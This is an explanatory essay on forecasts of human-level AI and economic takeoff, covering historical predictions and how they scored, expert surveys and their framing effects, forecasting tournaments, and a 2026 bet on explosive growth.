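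In the low case, computing becomes practically free and stops contributing to growth, while the rest of the economy carries on as usual. In the high case, a growing share of the economy improves at the pace of computers. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990. He noted that a few years of growth at 70% would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it wasn't exactly Kurzweil's Singularity. Steady growth of about 3% requires an elasticity very close to 1. Economists call this a knife-edge result because only one value gives stability.

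It resembles the model of self-improvement, where k = 0 separates an explosion from a slowdown. But the two numbers are independent. Software could improve explosively while people found little more for it to do, or improve steadily and spread everywhere.

Quiggin suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. A reader of the first post objected that elasticity is a symptom and not a cause, since demand will turn out to be elastic if computers can take over practically everything and won't otherwise. That criticism is fair. The elasticity gives us something to measure, but we can't predict it without knowing what the machines will be able to do.

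In October 2026 he reissued the review as Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, saying it already contained the analysis people now needed for AI. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026), a second reissue in November, applies the argument to the price of running AI models. That price is falling fast and use is growing fast, but the companies building data centres need use to grow faster than the price falls. He writes that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, but that most of the money invested in data centres will be lost if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but thinks nobody can tell for sure.

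So far the economic data shows no sign of runaway growth. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectations with US growth from 2002 to 2024, which stayed on its old trend. Growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, in the recovery from COVID-19. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) devised several tests of whether growth was about to take off, most of which depend on how easily information can replace ordinary labour and capital. He concluded that a Singularity was not near. His data predates ChatGPT, but in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, Quiggin (2026) still saw very little productivity growth in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release.

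That is evidence against a Singularity already under way. It is weaker evidence against one in 2030, because runaway improvement in a few companies' software could begin before national accounts recorded anything unusual, just as the three columns of the first table start out almost the same.

### The growth bet of August 2026

Benjamin Moll, a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, have bet money on this question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which they and three others agreed on the social network X in mid-August. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The US economy last grew that fast when it mobilised for the Second World War.

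| For explosive growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The odds of 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. MacAskill expects to profit if he thinks the chance is higher, and Moll if he thinks it is lower.

The parties wrote the rules to exclude false alarms. They compare each quarter's output with the highest quarterly output reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. "Per person" means per human being, even if official statistics come to include AI systems in the population. If the first figures show growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. They adjust the stakes for inflation, and if MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity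 that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody holds the money in the meantime, so payment depends on the parties' honour.

A threshold of 15% is demanding. If most of the economy kept growing at 2% a year, about a fifth of it would have to grow at 70%, the rate Quiggin saw in communications. MacAskill could therefore lose even if machines were rapidly redesigning themselves in 2033, because factories, laws or customers hadn't adapted. He could also win without an intelligence explosion if ordinary AI spread through the economy as quickly as Quiggin's high case allows.

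The odds of the bet may also understate how likely his side thinks explosive growth is. If the world economy grew by 15% a year, most people would soon be much richer, so a dollar would be worth less to them. Anyone who still accepts 4 to 1 probably puts the chance somewhat above 20%.

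## The record of dated predictions

William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll may have to wait until 2034 to settle their bet on growth, but the dates in many older AI forecasts have already passed. The best-known forecasts gave dates that were far too early, and people often cite them as a reason to ignore today's forecasts. However, some were milder than the quoted versions suggest, and sceptics have also made predictions that were wrong by decades.

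### Chess within ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also expected that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Some books date these predictions to 1957 and others to 1958. In an email to William Rapaport, Simon (1998) explained that he and Newell made them at a meeting in 1957 and published them the next year. He added that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test.

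Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence Simon and Newell gave. One computer designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. These were real achievements, but they showed only that a program could make a start on each task. Simon and Newell had no way to measure how far these programs were from mastery.

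In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. The predicted theorem came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since the 1930s.

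Chess mattered so much because many early researchers thought that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to track down the original texts of many early forecasts, gives this belief as one reason for the researchers' optimism. The belief was wrong, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Even a perfect forecast of its victory would have been little help in predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

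Kurzweil's forecast of the same milestone was much more accurate. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) lists this among his successes. When he wrote the book, chess programs had been playing in tournaments for years, so a forecaster could extend the measured trend in their performance.

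### What Simon, Good and Minsky wrote

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which makes its deadline 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as work in rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving.

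This context softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Under comparative advantage, people can keep a job that a machine can do if the machine is worth more doing something else. Simon's caveat therefore limits how many jobs he expected machines to take, but not what he expected them to be capable of, and in 1980 machines were nowhere near that capable.

I. J. Good made at least four forecasts, the best known in 1965. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. This assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he reasoned that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only a little more than that. He guessed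 that all this, including the explosion in science that would follow, would come in 1978. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not by 2000, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate was 20 years away in 1959 and 24 years away in 1970.

Marvin Minsky, who helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, was cautious at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime, which no outcome could prove wrong. In 1967 he went further, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is about thirty years, the prediction came due in 1997 and was wrong, though it describes the AI systems of 2026 far better.

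The most extravagant forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach, who quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. According to Darrach, Minsky added that the machine would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser gives further reasons to distrust Darrach, who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

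Minsky's actual view in 1970 is unclear. He later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, when the optimism of the 1960s had become embarrassing. It is fairer to judge Minsky by the 1967 sentence, which he published himself.

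### Forecasts that were too late

Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND contains the best-known sceptical forecast of the period. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, rate him highly for an outsider. He foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he understood why computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also wrote that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do, and that nobody could yet work directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought people would eventually have to turn to non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they have since become much more capable.

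In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016.

Even Hans Moravec, a noted optimist, was too cautious about hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated that matching the brain would take ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of his later figure, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed by 2030. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed it in about 2017. He also predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, a deadline that falls in 2038.

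Stuart Armstrong has collected and graded many such forecasts, and the collection includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he says he no longer stands by that date. Like Aaronson, he abandoned a forecast set centuries ahead long before anyone could have tested it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957, published 1958 | Computer is world chess champion | By 1968 | Happened in 1997 |
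| Simon | 1960, often cited as 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | By 1980 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers reach their limits | Perhaps soon | Computers went far beyond them |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI substantially solved | Within a generation | Missed |
| Minsky, according to Darrach | 1970 | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
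| Kurzweil | 1980s | Computer beats the world chess champion | By 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 | Not yet due |
| Hut | 1997 | Computer beats people at Go | Perhaps 2097 or later | Happened in 2016 |
| Armstrong | 2007 | Human-level AI | 2207 | Not yet due, but he has withdrawn it |

The worst predictions in each direction were off by a similar factor. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for something that took forty, and Hut allowed a hundred for something that took nineteen. These are famous examples rather than a sample, so they don't show which kind of mistake is more common.

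### Were the early optimists typical?

Muehlhauser asked whether AI's history of hype is long enough that we should discount any new forecast. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when several leading researchers thought human-level AI might need only a couple of decades. Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. In 1977 McCarthy said that solving it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years.

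Not every wave of investment in AI has come with a promise of human-level machines. In the boom of the early 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring a computer order, and few people claimed that these would lead to human-level AI. The search behind the largest collection of forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. Senior researchers also warned against overselling. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott told his colleagues to guard against an "AI winter", a collapse that might follow if expectations rose too high.

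The optimists of the 1960s did not convince everyone. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was not at all converted. Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could possibly be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. When Minsky offered bets on what the machine would eventually read, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

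Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, took a similar view to Pierce's. He expected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a different kind of computer, in which no component had a simple function that anyone could describe, a description that fits neural networks well. In 1963 he called such research important but expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, and gave no date.

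Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed Simon and Minsky if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field in the 1960s, but that after 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that nobody can be sure of this in hindsight. He also found that some informed people doubted such forecasts at the time. In a 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists who answered expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, so Minsky's forecast was not the field's consensus.

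### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines how forecasters behave in general, which a few famous quotations can't show. It uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the collection for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) by searching the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI.

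The forecasters stated their predictions in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the median for a group of experts. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. The clearest pattern was a cluster of dates 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which included 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that there was some truth in the old joke that AI is always twenty years away.

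The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake, which Katja Grace explained in May 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. The published spreadsheet has a column for the method behind each prediction but none for expertise. One of the eight possible entries in the method column is "expert authority", which seems to mean that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. That label appears on 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they misread the column.

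As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appear in both groups, depending on whether they gave reasons on a particular occasion. Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, counts as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter does not. Because the two groups share some members, their predictions will naturally be similar.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version that leaves out duplicates, survey results, statements that weren't about general AI, and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years. With a few additions, it contains 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's single dates stayed at 2030 after the cleaning. Sorting people by the work they did made more difference. The table combines AI Impacts' medians for predictions since 2000 with figures that Armstrong calculated for the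 same groups after learning of the mistake. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general, human-level AI.

| Group | Median date (predictions since 2000) | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are tiny, with only six futurists and six others since 2000, but their predictions appear to differ. AGI researchers agree more closely with futurists than with other AI researchers, probably because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that this kind of self-selection makes experts' dates too early by something like decades. That was a reasonable suspicion before ChatGPT, but an unrepresentative group can still be right, and 2033 no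 longer looks wildly early.

The cluster around twenty years remains, but it is weaker. Armstrong still sees it in every group except "others", though the figure for the main body of AI researchers is only 27%. His method may have produced part of the cluster, because the midpoint of a range such as "within forty years" is twenty years away. AI Impacts similarly notes that "about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could produce dates fifty years apart, although people who use these phrases probably mean much the same thing.

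In AI Impacts' version, predictions from before and after 2000 imply about equally long waits, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait is only 0.13. The six predictions made before 1980 are an exception. All of them fall below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The founders of the field who published a date seem to have been unusually optimistic.

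Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these patterns. Of the 65 predictions, 5 come from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 71% of the collection. MIRI, whose contractors searched for the predictions, grew out of the same circle of futurists. Searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

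### Do people expect AI just before they die?

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that each expected this to happen around their own seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned her observation into the Maes–Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law is that people tend to predict a hoped-for technology for the latest date at which they could still live to see it. If that were true of AI, forecasts would be better evidence about the forecasters' fear of death than about computers.

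Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict AI near the end of their own lives, using the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of them, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is close to chance, since a ten-year window would contain 17% of the predictions if the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over sixty years.

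AI Impacts also compared people's ages with how long they expected to wait. If people chose dates near the end of their own life expectancy, a sixty-year-old should predict a much shorter wait than a thirty-year-old. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero. A few very distant dates can distort a correlation in a sample this small, but both tests support the same conclusion, and the misread column affects neither.

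Neither test rules out the looser version of the claim, that people tend to expect AI within their own lifetimes. But a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits that version even with no wish to live forever, so evidence for it would not show why people make such predictions.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for a meaningful score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made many short predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In October 2010 he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which he judged 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

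In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) organised an independent check of the predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and gave these in random order to nine volunteers, who rated each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose their own statements to assess. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for the predictions for 2019.

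| Graded by | Predictions for | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | Up to 6% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, and 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% | About 65% |

Generous deadlines explain little of the gap. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years from coming true, but Armstrong also allowed two extra years, until 2011. The gap also remains among the top grades alone. Kurzweil rated 78% of his predictions entirely correct, while the nine volunteers gave a plain "true" in 27% of their assessments.

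Most of the difference seems to come from how Kurzweil and the volunteers read the predictions. Armstrong told the volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil reads his own predictions much more loosely. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counts this as true because people carry phones and music players in their shirt pockets and on their belts. A reader in 1999 would surely have imagined a computer in the shirt itself. He also counts his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as true, because a few companies and military units had them, which is fairer because he had said only that such displays would exist.

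The two sides also divided the text differently. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is false, one grader may count four errors and another only one. Splitting a prediction can also raise Kurzweil's score. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave him credit for predicting that ordinary roads would still exist.

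Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for specific predictions ten years ahead, but think Kurzweil's grading of himself shows that he makes poor use of feedback. They would therefore trust his model of exponential trends more than his personal judgment. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% of them accurate. He cites Kurzweil's 2001 claim that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual rate in the United States was about 0.2 years per year.

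These percentages can't be compared without knowing how difficult the predictions were, because anyone can get a perfect score by predicting only what is almost certain to happen. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, which Caplan achieved mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

For judging Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045, which predictions he got wrong matters more than how many. The five predictions for 2019 that every volunteer assessor marked as false all concerned lifelike virtual presence or touch at a distance. Kurzweil also expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which had not arrived. A reader of Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better, though some, such as reliable speech recognition, had come true only in the previous few years. This record moderately supports the 2029 date, which depends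 on software that converses, but gives less support to the 2045 date, which requires hardware to keep improving at an accelerating rate. Luu says that chip engineers already knew in the early 2000s that the acceleration Kurzweil saw was temporary.

### Which forecasts get a score

People remember bold predictions. Simon and Minsky appear in almost every history of AI, but Shannon's doubts are much less well known, and most researchers of the time published no date at all. Collections of predictions have the same bias, because people who expect nothing dramatic have little reason to say so publicly. AI Impacts compared public statements with the answers similar people gave when asked, and found that the dates predicted in public statements were roughly a decade earlier.

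Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because so many are too vague to judge. Minsky's "within a generation" is just precise enough to be proved wrong, but hardly any outcome could contradict Shannon's "a long way in the future".

Sceptical forecasts also have an advantage unrelated to their quality. Until human-level AI arrives, a prediction of its date can fail only by being too early, so all 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were necessarily too early. Suppose that in 1960 one person predicted human-level AI in 30 years and another predicted it in 300, and that it arrives in 2035. The first forecast would have counted as a failure since 1990, while the second would not count as one until 2035, even though it would be wrong by 225 years and the first by only 45.

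Sceptics can give up this advantage by naming something narrower that machines will still be unable to do in a few years, as Yudkowsky asked his panel to do. Hut did so with Go, which is why we can say he was wrong. Correcting the bias towards bold statements requires asking for dates from people who would never have published one.

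## What expert surveys and forecasting tournaments say

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long machines would take to reach the intelligence of a human adult. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Of the respondents, 58% chose 50 years or less, which meant human-level AI by 2022, and 42% chose more than 50 years.

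Michie's survey is one of the few whose longest dated answer, fifty years, can now be checked. Strictly, the majority was wrong, because no machine in 2022 could do everything an adult's mind can do. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so those who said fifty years were much less wrong than Simon or Minsky were in the 1960s.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to machine learning researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round. The organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 of them (21%) replied. The main question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar, because it includes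 physical as well as intellectual work. Human-level AI, which requires only the intellectual work, could arrive well before machines meet it.

The 2022 round repeated almost all the earlier questions, and 738 people answered (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 the organisers added three conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard back from 2,778.

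In the 2016 survey, researchers gave such machines a 50% chance of existing by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys probably explains most of the change, although recruiting from more conferences in 2023 may also have contributed.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also produced a date of 2060 for machines that could do "every or almost every" human task. It included some people who had answered in 2016. Their group forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them to rule out chance. Researchers who saw the early language models first-hand did not yet conclude that human-level AI was getting nearer.

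Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so those who replied may differ from those who didn't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, so that it would not especially attract people with strong views on AI's dangers. They also looked up details of many people who had not replied. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level machines earlier. Correcting for this difference would make the forecast date slightly earlier. AI Impacts sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

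### Every task or every occupation?

The wording of the question matters far more than who answered it. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead, the point at which machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that these respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They could also ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

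The table shows the years by which the pooled answers reach 50%.

| Round | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than the milestone for tasks, but the researchers put it about seventy years later.

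This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. One likely cause is that the two questions brought different examples to mind. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. A person who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon, and then one doing an even harder job, will probably name a late date. "Every task" is more abstract, and a person may answer by thinking of typical tasks.

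Another survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), questioned people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. The step from 90% to 99% adds 25 years to the forecast. If researchers think of 90% of tasks when they read "every task" and of the hardest 1% when they read "every occupation", we would expect their forecasts for the two to differ by several decades.

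### What the median means

AI Impacts decided at random who got which question, so the two dates don't reflect a disagreement between optimists and pessimists. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. With groups that large, chance can't have put nearly all the pessimists in one of them. If the organisers had swapped the groups, each would have given roughly the other's date.

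Most researchers probably worked out a date for when machines will replace human labour only when they saw the question, and its wording influenced their answers. The survey therefore did not measure a belief the field already held. Averaging the two dates, which gives about 2081, would not recover one either.

The same answers are more informative about changes. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved earlier under both wordings, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations, so researchers did come to expect faster progress. How much their expectations changed is less clear. Rewording the question moves the date by 69 years, about five times the shift in the tasks forecast between those two rounds.

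Answers to the two wordings are also much closer for the near future. In 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, only ten years later. The wording therefore makes little difference to whether AI researchers consider very capable machines a serious possibility within a decade or two, though it does affect the year in which they expect them.

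Even for a single question wording, the published date depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgment. The result, 2047, is the year in which the researchers' average probability reaches 50%, which need not be a year that many of them find likely. If half were certain that the machines would arrive in 2040 and half were certain of 2200, the average would reach 50% in 2040 and stay there until 2200. If one person then switched from 2040 to 2200, the median date would move from 2040 to 2200.

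Earlier surveys used easier definitions and different respondents. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave this an even chance by about 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later. The definition requires only typical performance in most professions, so that date doesn't conflict with the later ones from AI Impacts. Few other surveys include a forecast of superintelligence, which is a step beyond capable machines towards a Singularity.

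### The tournament of 2022

Machine learning researchers know the technology, but few of them practise forecasting. Superforecasters are practised forecasters who have been unusually accurate in scored tournaments on shorter-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them.

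The outcomes of some of their questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results in September 2025. Participants had predicted how well AI would do by June 2025 on three standard tests: MATH, a set of school competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long texts. They had also estimated the chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

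| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more on every question. The olympiad forecast was the least accurate. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

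The four questions are not independent tests, because they cover the same technology over the same three years. ChatGPT came out after the tournament, and investment in AI then grew enormously, so one surprise may account for all four misses. Still, the result counts against the idea that skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI. Assuming that things will mostly continue as they are is a good rule for forecasting elections and wars, but it worked badly for the superforecasters on these AI questions.

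### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same group of people about once a month to track how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project, known as LEAP, which started with 339 experts, many of whom are not AI researchers. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

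The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

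The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century. Including it makes the chance by 2050 half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the year by which agreement is 62.5% likely, assuming it happens at all. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), that year is about 2058. This estimate is approximate because it treats medians from separate answers as one person's opinion, but the unconditional date must be later than 2050.

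When LEAP launched in November 2025, the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually say that each of several scenarios best described AI progress by 2030. It then mistakenly reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ because someone certain that progress will be slow can still expect a quarter of the panel to call it fast. After readers noticed the error, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

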